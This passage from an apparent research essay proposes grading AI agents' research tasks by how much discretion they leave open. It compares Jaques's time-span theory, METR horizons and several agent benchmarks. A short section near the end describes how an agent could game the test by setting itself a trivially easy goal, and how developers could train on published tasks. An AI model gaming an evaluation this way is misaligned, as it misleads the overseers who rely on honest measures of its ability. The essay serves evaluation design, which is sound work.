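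Weak feedback is the most convincing rival explanation. Two of the hardest tasks for their length in METR's original suite required agents to work out a hidden mathematical function when every query was costly. The goal was very clear, so discretion over goals can't explain the difficulty. Kwa and colleagues noticed that without easy checks, such as tests they could run, agents often couldn't tell whether their answers were right. Anthropic's experiments also support this explanation.

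The lack of feedback may also hurt agents during training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, so models may get little practice at work whose success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A good test should help agents immediately if they fail only because they can't check their work, but if they never learned to judge their work without one, it may help them on one task and leave them no better at the next.

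Tasks that leave the criteria for success open almost always provide weak feedback too. Chloe, for example, has to make a model more honest and decide how to measure honesty, so she can't run a test until she has chosen a measure. To separate the effects of discretion and weak feedback, an evaluator could give one group of agents a fixed goal but hide their scores, and let another group choose their own criterion but give them quick comments from an expert. If the first group failed and the second succeeded, the problem would be weak feedback rather than discretion.

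Novelty probably explains some of the failures at research but few of those in ordinary work. InnovationEval required a new idea, and models that knew the answer did better, though they were also newer models. But Anthropic's agents found new methods for the supervision problem and beat the human researchers. Novelty also differs from discretion, since a researcher deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe may need only familiar methods and still have a lot to decide.

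Open-ended work is harder to score, and its success rate depends heavily on the standard used. For a two-hour task, the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted imply that about 61% of answers are minimally sufficient, 50% are at least average and 26% are superior. The scorer's knowledge also matters. When METR had people grade changes to its software, maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91% and contractors' at 50–60%.

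Counting interventions can make open-ended work look harder than it is. Suppose an agent picks one of two reasonable ways to analyse an experiment, and the researcher steps in because she prefers the other. OpenAI's unaided success rate would not count that task as a success, even if the agent's analysis would have been just as good. She would have less reason to step in on a tightly specified task.

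The remedy is to have people do the same open-ended tasks, without telling the scorers who did each one. METR's verdict on the AI-designed evaluations, for example, would be much more damning if its staff found half of their colleagues' first drafts useful than if they found only one in twenty useful.

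## Which assumptions about human jobs fail for AI agents?

People who grade jobs can assume that each job has one holder, who works at a human pace, can usually do simpler work too, and answers for the result. None of this is reliably true of AI agents. An agent's speed and permissions cause the most trouble for measuring autonomy by time span, because they change the deadline or the review interval even when the work stays the same. Agents that work in teams or have uneven abilities are hard to describe with any single score, including one based directly on discretion.

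### Faster work shortens the deadline

Suppose an agent takes over the research engineer's four-month evaluation of a new model and finishes it in two days. Her manager would soon set two-day deadlines. By Jaques's rule, which ranks a job by its longest target completion time, the job would fall from stratum II to stratum I. Yet somebody would still have to decide what to test and how bad the results must be to delay the release.

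Jaques thought long tasks were complex partly because circumstances change along the way. Not much changes in two days, so his followers could fairly reply that some of the difficulty has gone. But the shorter time doesn't remove the difficulty of questions that were open from the start, such as what the company needs to know about the model.

The agent's running time is no better a measure of autonomy. Anthropic notes that faster models and subagents (agents that another agent launches to share the work) shorten each stretch of work. Its "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 runs the same model but produces output 2.5 times faster, so a 50-minute stretch could shrink to 20 minutes without any change in what the agent decides.

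An evaluator could instead use the deadline a person would get, count the decisions made between reviews, or measure how long an error takes to become apparent. The table applies these alternatives to the evaluation, using invented figures. The engineer's manager reviews only the finished work, while the agent's manager reviews the work at the end of each of the two days.

| Measure | Engineer | Agent |
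|---|---|---|
| Target completion time (Jaques's rule) | 4 months | 2 days |
| Deadline a person would get | 4 months | 4 months |
| Important decisions between reviews | 60 | 30 |
| Time until a bad decision shows | 6 months | 6 months |

The easiest repair is to grade each task by the deadline a manager would give a person, so that grades stay the same as models get faster. METR does something similar when it measures tasks in human labour time. But deadlines for people also allow for weekends, meetings and other projects, and they usually get longer as the work does. Among tasks where the ratio of deadline to working hours is similar, this measure would add little to METR's. It also requires a manager who knows how long a person would get, and such managers will become harder to find for work that only agents do.

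Counting decisions comes closer to measuring discretion. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. The paper distinguishes the length of the whole task (H, here ten days) from the interval at which the "principal", the person who set the goal, attends to it (A, here one day). The agent woke 211 times to read its records, decide what to do and act, or about 26 times for each of the eight days it ran on a timer. With the same daily review, an agent that woke twice a day would have made far fewer decisions on its own.

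Jaques's followers would probably call this a ten-day task, because the person answered questions but never took the work back. Counting decisions also has problems. Many of the 211 wakings may only have confirmed that a job was still running. A clumsy agent also makes more decisions than a good one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. An evaluator should therefore count the decisions a task requires, not the ones an agent makes. As the table shows, dividing the count by the number of reviews makes the result depend on how often the manager chooses to review the work.

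Measuring the delay before an error shows is the fix closest to Jaques's own method, since he used it for jobs such as the airline pilot's. An agent can't shorten this delay much. It might decide in a minute to scale up a post-training recipe, but it would still need a large, two-month training run to find out whether that was a mistake.

Evaluators could measure some of these delays in records of agents' work. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Part of that delay came from the agents' inattention, since evidence against the error appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. To measure the delay due to the task rather than the agents'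 slowness to notice, an evaluator would have to record when the evidence became available.

Even then, a task with a long delay may leave little to decide, as Jaques's critics could say of a two-year corrosion test. The delay does weaken feedback, and agents may fail for that reason instead. It is therefore more useful to record the delay separately than to grade the task by it. The number of decisions a task requires is the best of these substitutes for time span.

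### Who holds the job when agents work in teams?

OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August and for 5.7 per researcher in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). At eight hours per workday, the October figure is 45.6 agent-hours a day per researcher. More than two-thirds of the researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, so much of that time was parallel work. The ratio doesn't measure the level at which any of these agents worked, because the same total could come from six agents working 7.6 hours each on substantial projects or from a hundred subagents each running a 27-minute errand.

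When a researcher splits a long project into short tasks for AI agents, it makes sense to assign the project's level of work to the researcher. Managers have always split projects this way, and Jaques assigned the long time span to the manager, who is responsible for the whole project. If Chloe breaks her honesty project into 20 tightly specified experiments, the agents that run them are doing level 1 work on Rowbottom and Billis's scale, however good the project turns out to be.

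This answer works less well when agents split up the work themselves. Nijkamp and colleagues arranged their system in seven levels by time scale, from single actions lasting seconds to a goal lasting a week. The levels resemble Jaques's strata, but span days rather than decades. The person worked only at the top two. Below them, a "driver" (a session of a more capable model) planned the work, wrote instructions for worker agents and judged their results. The driver lost its working memory 47 times and resumed from written files. Only the system as a whole, not any single session, carried the job through all ten days.

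Grading one agent from a team can be misleading. In one episode, three worker sessions had tried to get a large model to train on a single machine, and each step still took 958 seconds. The driver then wrote down six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker new directions every half hour. Within one session, the worker cut the step time to 180 seconds. Grading the worker alone on this result would credit it with the driver's judgment.

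A sensible rule is to grade the whole system between one human decision and the next. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, also favour evaluating whole systems, because their parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. An evaluator who wants to compare two models would therefore need to give them the same tools and surrounding software. The problem matters less for judging how far a company has automated its research, since the company uses the whole system.

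The rule also requires evaluators to exclude the decisions people made. Over the ten days, the agent escalated 25 matters, and the project record lists nine decisions that only the person was allowed to make. Those nine shouldn't count towards the agent's grade.

### Agents that can do hard work may fail at easy work

A series of levels is most useful if anyone who can do level 3 work can also do levels 1 and 2. Employers can usually rely on this with human workers. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains that employers concentrate on the skills that distinguish candidates because they assume every adult has the same basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate. An AI system may know more than any person and still lack one of these basic abilities.

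People's abilities are uneven too, and nobody would put a brilliant research director in stratum I because she is hopeless at spreadsheets. Jaques could say that levels concern capacity for judgment, which is separate from knowledge and skill, so an agent that fails at something simple just lacks a skill. But the director's employer can guess which skills she might lack and give her an assistant, while an agent's gaps are much harder to find. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if nobody can tell where it is unreliable.

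Suppose two agents each choose their methods, their criteria for success and which project to pursue. The figures below are invented, and the last row assumes that mistakes are independent and that a project fails if any of the three decisions is wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Good choice of method | 90% | 60% |
| Good choice of criteria | 60% | 60% |
| Good choice of project | 30% | 60% |
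| Average | 60% | 60% |
| All three right | 16% | 22% |

Agent A is much better for someone like Ana, who has a fixed test and needs only a method, while Agent B is more likely to get a whole project right. Their averages are equal, so a company that saw only those would have no reason to prefer either agent.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) shows how a total score can hide weaknesses. It gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, but found that AI systems of the time had very uneven abilities, with strengths that compensated for serious weaknesses. For example, an agent with no lasting memory might reread its whole project record before each decision. It would seem to remember everything until the record became too long to read.

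A profile reports a separate score for each ability. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten abilities, including planning and knowledge of one's own limits, and comparing the results for each with those of a broad sample of adults. Prunty and colleagues use 18 abilities and rate how much of each a test question requires, from 0 to 5. They compare this to high jumping, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts more than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar.

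Their way of combining a profile with a job is less convincing. They ask employees to weigh how important each ability is for their work, then use these weights to calculate an overall suitability score. They acknowledge that the score doesn't test whether an agent reaches the level the work demands, so a system could score well on a task while lacking something essential to it, which a profile should prevent.

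Their results suggest that the gaps may be predictable. Among the six AI systems they tested, scores differed more between abilities than between model families. If agents tend to share the same weaknesses, an evaluator could learn where to look for them. Profiles still require more testing than a single grade, because each score needs enough tasks of its own, and a forecaster can't plot 18 numbers as one trend. It is also unclear whether agents need a profile. If nearly every agent that succeeds at the higher grades also succeeds at the lower ones, a single grade loses little information.

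### What could replace felt-fair pay?

Jaques checked his measurements against the pay that people felt was fair for their own jobs. An agent has no wage, and if a researcher asked it to name a fair one, it would probably repeat what its training data implied about human salaries. This check is less of a loss because rank alone could have produced much of the correlation between his measurements and felt-fair pay. But those pay judgments came from people who had done the work, and a discretion scale still needs some check besides its own raters.

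The assumption that workers are accountable for their decisions also fails for agents. Jaques counted only the time during which a worker had to answer for their judgment. An agent can't lose its job, and the researcher who assigned the work remains responsible for it. A test still works without accountability, because it only has to show what the agent decided and how good the decision was. Time span is harder to apply, because if only the researcher answers for a two-month training run, the two months belong to the researcher's job even if an agent made every decision.

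For tasks that people still do, evaluators could keep Jaques's check by asking those people what the work should pay. They could also ask more directly what it demands. Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six fields about what their own work required, arguing that experts are bad at predicting what an unfamiliar AI system can do but good at describing their own jobs. These descriptions should also stay valid longer than predictions about models, because jobs change more slowly. However, raters who grade discretion would be making much the same judgment as the workers, so agreement between the two groups could just mean they share a prejudice.

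In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. This figure is closer to a price, but it measures the agents' usefulness rather than their discretion, and a fast agent that made no decisions could be extremely useful. The choice was also hypothetical.

A better check would be to give the same task to several skilled people and compare their choices, which should differ more often the more the instructions leave open. Ten people converting a program under a strict style guide would produce similar code, while ten people designing a test of honesty would probably produce ten different tests. This check doesn't depend on anyone's pay, rank or opinion of the task. People also differ when some of them make mistakes, so evaluators would need to exclude plain errors.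 They would also need to recruit from more than one organisation, because colleagues with the same training may agree on a question that the instructions leave open.

### Risk can shorten the leash

A manager may check an agent's work every hour because the agent has poor judgment or because one mistake would be very expensive. The review interval is the same in both cases, so it isn't a reliable measure of the agent's judgment. Human jobs have this problem too, but it is worse for agents because some of the abilities that make them useful also make them dangerous.

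On 7 August, for example, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. Someone who judged models by how freely the company used them would have rated Astra lower just as OpenAI became more worried about what it could do.

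Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Neither job usually leaves much to decide. The agents that checked computers probably had no better judgment than those that retrieved medical records, and people had more reason to stay involved in retrieving the records.

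People also don't supervise agents more closely on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may bring the harder tasks. Low involvement can therefore mean that the work is harmless, that the user trusts the agent, or that there is too much to check.

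A simple model shows how risk distorts a trend:

observed interval = min(C, S)

C is the longest interval between reviews that the agent's judgment would justify, S is the longest that the risk allows, and the actual interval is the shorter of the two. Suppose half of a company's tasks are risky enough to need daily review, and the other half could go 20 days without one. If C is two days, the average interval is 1.5 days. If a new model raises C to ten days, the average rises to 5.5 days, so a fivefold improvement looks less than fourfold. If the company also trusts the new model with more dangerous work, and 90% of its tasks now need daily review, the average is only 1.9 days, which hides most of the improvement.

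Data from real use can also exaggerate progress. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate has changed, so agents' success rates may have risen partly because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled in that time, which suggests real improvement, but staff may also have become more willing to let it work without intervening.

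Jaques's interview avoids part of this problem, because an anxious manager's hourly checks don't shorten the task if the agent may keep working. The interview doesn't help when a company reserves the decision itself for people, as OpenAI does with scaling. In ordinary programming, permission seems likely to catch up with ability, since unnecessary reviews waste researchers' time. That is much less likely for decisions about training and deploying powerful models, where a company may want a person to decide however good the agent becomes.

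Companies could make their records more informative by noting why each review happened and whether it changed anything. If researchers overrule an agent in one decision out of 200 but still check every one, risk explains the checking better than poor judgment by the agent does. This inference holds only if the reviewers pay attention, because people who approve everything without reading it would produce a similar record.

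## How could an evaluation score the discretion an AI agent can handle?

An evaluator could give AI agents several versions of one research problem, each leaving more for them to decide than the last, and measure how far their success rate falls. Nobody has run this test in full. The five grades, the rules for assigning them and the formula that combines them with task length are a proposal. Researchers have tried some parts of the test, including hints of varying detail, instructions with gaps, and expert grading of open-ended research.

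### One problem in five versions

Suppose a small language model often invents facts when it doesn't know the answer to a question. Every version of the task supplies this model, the same file of 5,000 questions with correct answers, and the same computing budget, and only the instructions differ.

| Grade | Instructions | What the agent must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0: steps given | "Ask the model each question ten times. If it is right fewer than three times, replace the answer in the file with 'I don't know'. Train the model on the file with the supplied settings, run the supplied test and report the score." | Almost nothing |
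| 1: method given | "Train the model to say 'I don't know' when it is likely to be wrong. Raise its score on the supplied test as far as you can." | Which questions to treat as unknown, and the training settings |
| 2: goal and test given | "Raise the model's score on the supplied test as far as you can, by any method that doesn't train on the test questions." | The method |
| 3: goal given without a test | "Make the model invent fewer facts without making it less useful, and show that you have succeeded." | The method and the measure of success |
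| 4: only a broad aim given | "Make this model more trustworthy, and show that your work has helped." | Which problem to work on, the method and the measure of success |

The supplied test gives one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong answer. A model that gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong scores 20. If it learns to decline 30 of the questions it got wrong and five it got right, it scores 45. At grade 3, the agent has to invent a scoring rule like this and decide how much to penalize a refusal.

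Some tasks don't fit on this ladder. Ben had to follow a fixed training recipe and then decide whether the model was honest enough to release, so he had no choice of method but had to work out for himself what counted as honest enough. Raters should therefore separately record how much discretion a task leaves over the method, the criterion and the choice of problem, even if the evaluator reports a single grade.

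### Tests that varied the hints

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent. It is based on a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, as fast as possible. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code behind one record and had to match the next. Some agents got no hint, while others got pseudocode (an outline of the program), a prose description, a short mock research paper, or a combination. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it recovered half.

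Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three hints. These models are now old. Every agent also had a fixed goal and test, so the experiment covers only the lower grades. A lower grade doesn't guarantee an easier task, though, because an agent that chooses its own method can pick one it is able to carry out. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted the complex changes in the hint and wrote faulty code.

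In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) gave agents a research paper and its code with some functions removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the results 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% of the time with two missing. Extra work, rather than greater openness, explains most of the fall, because an agent with an independent 36.5% chance of getting each function right would get both right 13% of the time. The research paper also still described what the missing code should do.

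*Act As a Real Researcher*, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer to covering the full range of grades. It sorts its tasks into four levels, from guided subtasks (32% of the total) to open-ended problems that the agent has to define for itself (13%). But each level contains different tasks, so agents might do worse at the top level because those tasks are longer or need more expertise. Using the same problem at every grade avoids much of this difficulty.

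An agent can also change a task's grade while working on it. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gives the agent a goal without steps and lets it decide whether to open a hint. An evaluator who offered hints in the five-version test would have to record which agents opened them, because an agent that reads the recommended method is no longer working at grade 2.

### Benchmarks with incomplete instructions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools), making 20,160 runs in all. An attempt succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and kept to all its constraints.

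| Instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

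These large falls don't show that agents use discretion badly, because only the original task's answer counted as correct. In one example, the complete instructions asked for the number of lines in a file. The version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce, so an agent that wrote a sensible summary would fail. No agent succeeded when the constraints were missing, because the agents broke rules they hadn't been told about. A test of discretion has to accept any answer that a competent person could defend.

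In most of these cases, a good worker would ask. Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, but in *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a simulated user who did. They made 285 variants of existing tasks by removing information. On 100 variants of tasks that involve using software tools, the missing information cut the share that Claude Opus 4.5 completed at least once in three attempts from 100% to 47%, and asking questions raised it to 78%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained about as much from asking, but it asked in 97% of its attempts and gained about half as much per question as Claude did.

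How often the agents asked questions also depended on what they were told about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. An evaluator should therefore use the same words in all five versions to describe how disruptive a question would be.

Deleting part of an instruction doesn't always leave the agent more to decide. Shortening "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" produces a different task that is just as well specified. Pu and colleagues screened out such variants, and anyone writing the five versions should do the same. Omitting a file's name doesn't add discretion either, because the agent then has to find a fact rather than make a decision.

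### How raters would assign the grades

Raters would see a task's instructions and files, but not the job title, salary, employer, completion time or any agent's result. Two people who have done the task would first list the decisions it requires. For the model that invents facts, their list might include which questions the model can't answer, how to train it, how to weigh a refusal against a wrong answer, and whether inventing facts is the right problem to fix. Each rater would then mark every decision as settled or open. The most far-reaching open decision would determine the grade, so a task in which the agent must choose the measure of success would get at least a 3.

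Three raters would grade each task separately, and none would see two versions of the same problem, because a rater who did could just put them in order. The evaluator could then calculate a weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to a disagreement of three grades than to a disagreement of one. If raters often confused grades 1 and 2 but agreed on the rest, the evaluator could merge those two grades.

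Raters who agree may still share a mistake, such as treating difficult work as open-ended. To check for this, the evaluator should include tasks that are difficult but closed, such as a long calculation by a known method, and tasks that are easy but open, such as choosing a theme for an office party. Raters who give the calculation the higher grade are measuring difficulty rather than discretion. Comparing several skilled people's choices on the same task would be a further check.

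A language model could do some of the rating. When Wang and colleagues had one match benchmark tasks to occupations and skills, its agreement with two human annotators was about 90%. But deciding which choices matter in a research project is less routine, so people should at least rate a random sample.

### How to score an answer when several could be right

A program can score grades 0 to 2, but grades 3 and 4 need experts. A drop in the success rate between grades 2 and 3 might therefore only mean that the experts are stricter than the program. To check this, the evaluator should have experts judge at least a sample from every grade by the same standard, such as whether they would use the result or do the work again. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) applies this standard to a newsletter article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback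 with about 40 comments, the Epoch AI author still preferred to rewrite the article from scratch.

As a baseline, skilled people would do the same tasks in the same amount of time, and the experts would judge all the answers blind. An editor would put the answers in the same format, since an agent's layout or phrasing could reveal which answers are its own.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used judges who had written the two unpublished papers whose questions the agents tackled. The questions didn't hint at an approach, so these tasks were close to grade 3. The judges gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a six-point scale. They knew the subject extremely well, but they also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary blind reviewers avoid these biases but tend to know the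 subject less well, and their decisions can be inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A reasonable compromise would be to use three blind judges who have each worked on a closely related question.

A single verdict doesn't show which decision went wrong, so the evaluator should also read the agent's logs. One agent in that study planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also got AI reviews that identified many of the flaws the human experts later found, but responded mainly by adding caveats.

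Experts can also approve a persuasive answer that turns out to be wrong, so replication matters. For the model that invents facts, another team could test the agent's method on a second model and new questions. This test would catch methods that work only in the original setting, as happened with Anthropic's supervision experiment. An evaluator could publish a provisional score immediately and a final score after replication, perhaps three months later.

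#### Did the agent notice a problem, and did it ask?

Some tasks should contain a false premise. For example, 300 of the supposedly correct answers could be wrong, or the instructions could say that the model mostly invents facts about medicine when the records show it mostly invents facts about law. A good agent would report the error before building on it. The evaluator would also need unaltered tasks, to catch agents that object to everything.

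Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested something similar with 300 programming and database tasks. Each contained several gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that agents generally discovered only as they worked. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, and 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves when to ask. To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

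Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks five questions and resolves four of the gaps has 80% precision and 80% recall, so it scores 80%. If it needs 50 questions to resolve the same four gaps, its precision falls to 8% and its score to 14.5%. The formula penalises both agents that ask about everything and agents that guess.

On an open-ended task, the list of gaps should include missing facts but not decisions that belong to the agent. An agent can fairly ask which computers it may use on a task of any grade. But if it asks how to measure honesty when that is the main decision of a grade 3 task, it is handing the decision back to the supervisor, who should reply that it is the agent's to make. The evaluator should also record when the agent asks, because an answer can be less useful later in the task. For example, learning that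 the data were faulty doesn't help much on the last day. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier methods for deciding when to ask assume that an answer is equally useful at any stage.

### Combining the grade with task length

With enough results, an evaluator can estimate the effects of length and discretion together. METR's curve with an added term for discretion can also be written like this, with t in hours:

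logit P = a − b·log₂(t) − c·d

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, P/(1 − P), and it is zero when P is 50%. The number a reflects the agent's general ability. The penalties for each doubling of length and each extra grade are b and c, previously written as β and γ.

Suppose a is 4, b is 0.5 and c is 1, which are invented values. For an eight-hour task at grade 0, log₂(8) is 3, so the logit is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the chance of success is 92%. At grade 3 the logit is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. The table also shows how each of two improvements would change the agent's 50% horizon.

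| Grade | Success on an eight-hour task | 50% horizon | 50% horizon if a rises to 5 | 50% horizon if c falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 256 hours | 1,024 hours | 256 hours |
| 1 | 82% | 64 hours | 256 hours | 128 hours |
| 2 | 62% | 16 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 | 38% | 4 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 4 | 18% | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |

Each extra grade makes a task as much harder for the original agent as doubling its length twice, so the agent's horizon falls by a factor of four. If a rises to 5, the agent gets better at all tasks. If c falls to 0.5, it improves only at tasks that leave something open, and it improves most at the most open ones. At grade 2, both changes raise the horizon from 16 hours to 64. They would therefore look the same on a suite made up entirely of grade 2 tasks, although they have very different implications for automating research.

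### Why length and grade must vary independently

The formula can separate the effects of length and discretion only if the suite contains short tasks with high grades and long tasks with low grades. Suppose instead that task length quadruples with each grade, from one hour at grade 0 to 256 hours at grade 4. Then log₂(t) equals 2d, and the formula reduces to logit P = 4 − 2d. The evaluator would get the same results if only length mattered (b = 1, c = 0) or only discretion did (b = 0, c = 2). Yet for an eight-hour task at grade 3, the predicted success rate is 38% with the original values, 73% with length alone and 12% with discretion alone.

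A weaker correlation between grade and the logarithm of length also increases the number of tasks needed for a given precision, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the evaluator needs about five times as many tasks as when the two are unrelated.

Some short tasks in AI research have high grades. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and concluded that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's productivity. The scaling-up decision is one example, whereas converting a large program under a strict style guide is a long task with a low grade.

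People will usually need longer for the open versions of a problem than for the closed ones. The evaluator can even this out by adding work to the closed versions, for example by having the agent repeat the prescribed steps on several models. Tasks at grades 3 and 4 are also harder to time, because people can keep improving their work for as long as the evaluator allows. The evaluator could give separate groups four, eight and 16 hours, and define the task's length as the shortest allowance with which half the people produce a usable result.

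### Interventions and slow feedback

If a person makes a decision that the version leaves to the agent, the attempt should count as a failure at that version's grade. If a supervisor tells an agent on a grade 3 task how to measure success, the agent is now doing a grade 2 task. The evaluator still shouldn't add the attempt to the grade 2 results, because people mostly step in when an agent is struggling.

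Some help does not reduce an agent's discretion. Kirgis and colleagues logged all their interventions, which included fixing a software bug, extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. Fixing the bug left the agents' discretion intact, but asking for a rewrite reduced it, because deciding whether a paper is clear enough to submit is part of the work.

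To separate the effects of slow feedback from those of discretion, the evaluator could also run the grade 2 version with the scores hidden until the end and check whether success falls as far as it does at grade 3.

### What it would cost

A suite with five tasks for each combination of five grades and four lengths (one, four, 16 and 64 hours) would have 100 tasks. Having three people attempt each would take 6,375 hours, or about three and a half years of one person's working time. Without the 64-hour tasks, it would take 1,575 hours.

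That is a one-off cost, but the evaluator would have to pay experts again to grade every new model's answers. If a model made six attempts at each of the 30 remaining tasks at grades 3 and 4, and three experts each spent an hour on every answer, scoring that model would take 540 hours of expert time. An hour may well be too little. Kirgis and colleagues say in-depth grading takes experts days, which is partly why they studied only two papers.

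A sensible pilot would use ten problems of about eight hours, each in five versions. It would show fairly cheaply whether the success rate falls from one grade to the next, though it couldn't estimate the effect of task length. A fall as large as the one in the example, from 92% to 38%, would be easy to detect.

### How agents and developers could game it

At grades 3 and 4, an agent could set itself an easy goal. Told to make a model more trustworthy, it might improve only the model's punctuation and prove that it had done so. The experts should therefore judge whether the agent chose a worthwhile problem as well as whether it solved it.

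Adding more detailed instructions to prevent this lowers the grade. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, scientists described research directions in two or three sentences each. Claude then expanded each description into a full specification and a scoring rubric, and the scientists made 112 edits to the results. The specifications state the conditions for success, so a direction that began near grade 4 may reach the agent closer to grade 2. In the five-version test, experts could still use a detailed rubric as long as the agent didn't see it.

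Developers could also train their models on the published tasks, so Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their 300 tasks private. When they rewarded a small model for asking good questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks and vice versa, which suggests that it learned a general skill. But a developer that trained for the five-version test could raise its score without improving the agent's judgment in real research, so evaluators would need new problems regularly.

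### Results that would show the grade adds nothing

The evaluator should fit the formula with and without the grade on some of the problems, then use both versions to predict success on the others. If the grade doesn't improve the predictions, METR's simpler measure is better. The grade would also be redundant if its effect disappeared once the evaluator accounted for how much feedback each task provides.

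If people's success falls as steeply as the agents' does as tasks demand more discretion, the grade still predicts failure, but it doesn't show a weakness specific to AI. Open-ended work may just be harder for anyone to do to an expert's satisfaction.

The formula also assumes that every step between grades carries the same penalty. The evaluator can test this by estimating a separate penalty for each step. Agents have done very well on tasks that leave the method open but fix how the result is scored, so most of the drop in performance will probably come between grades 2 and 3. In that case, recording only whether a task comes with a test would be almost as informative as using all five grades, and much less work.

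### How the design compares with GovAI's measures

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. The table shows the six most relevant to discretion.

| Proposed measure | What it would show | Relation to the five-version test |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on AI research evaluations | What agents can do in tests | The five-version test would be one of these |
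| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the work | Running them at each grade would show where human help matters most |
| Survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much discretion agents exercise in major decisions | Covers decisions too large to reproduce in a test |
| Software that tracks researchers' time | Whether researchers spend more time directing and reviewing AI | Shows whether better test results reduce supervision |
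| Record of defects in AI's work | How often AI makes errors and how long people take to find them | Provides the slow feedback that a test can't wait for |
| List of actions that AI may take, with the approval each needs | How much discretion the company grants | Shows whether permission matches tested ability |

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks leave out the ambiguous objectives and messy feedback of real research, and they want more evaluations of tasks such as choosing research ideas. The five-version test would help fill that gap. Most of their other measures concern what companies let agents do and what happens as a result, which no capability test can measure.

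The permission list would be especially useful alongside the test. If a company lets agents run 16-hour projects at grade 3 without review, but their tested horizon at that grade is four hours, it is trusting them with more than they can reliably handle. If the agents do well at grade 3 but the company lets them work alone only at grade 1, caution explains their limited role better than lack of ability does.

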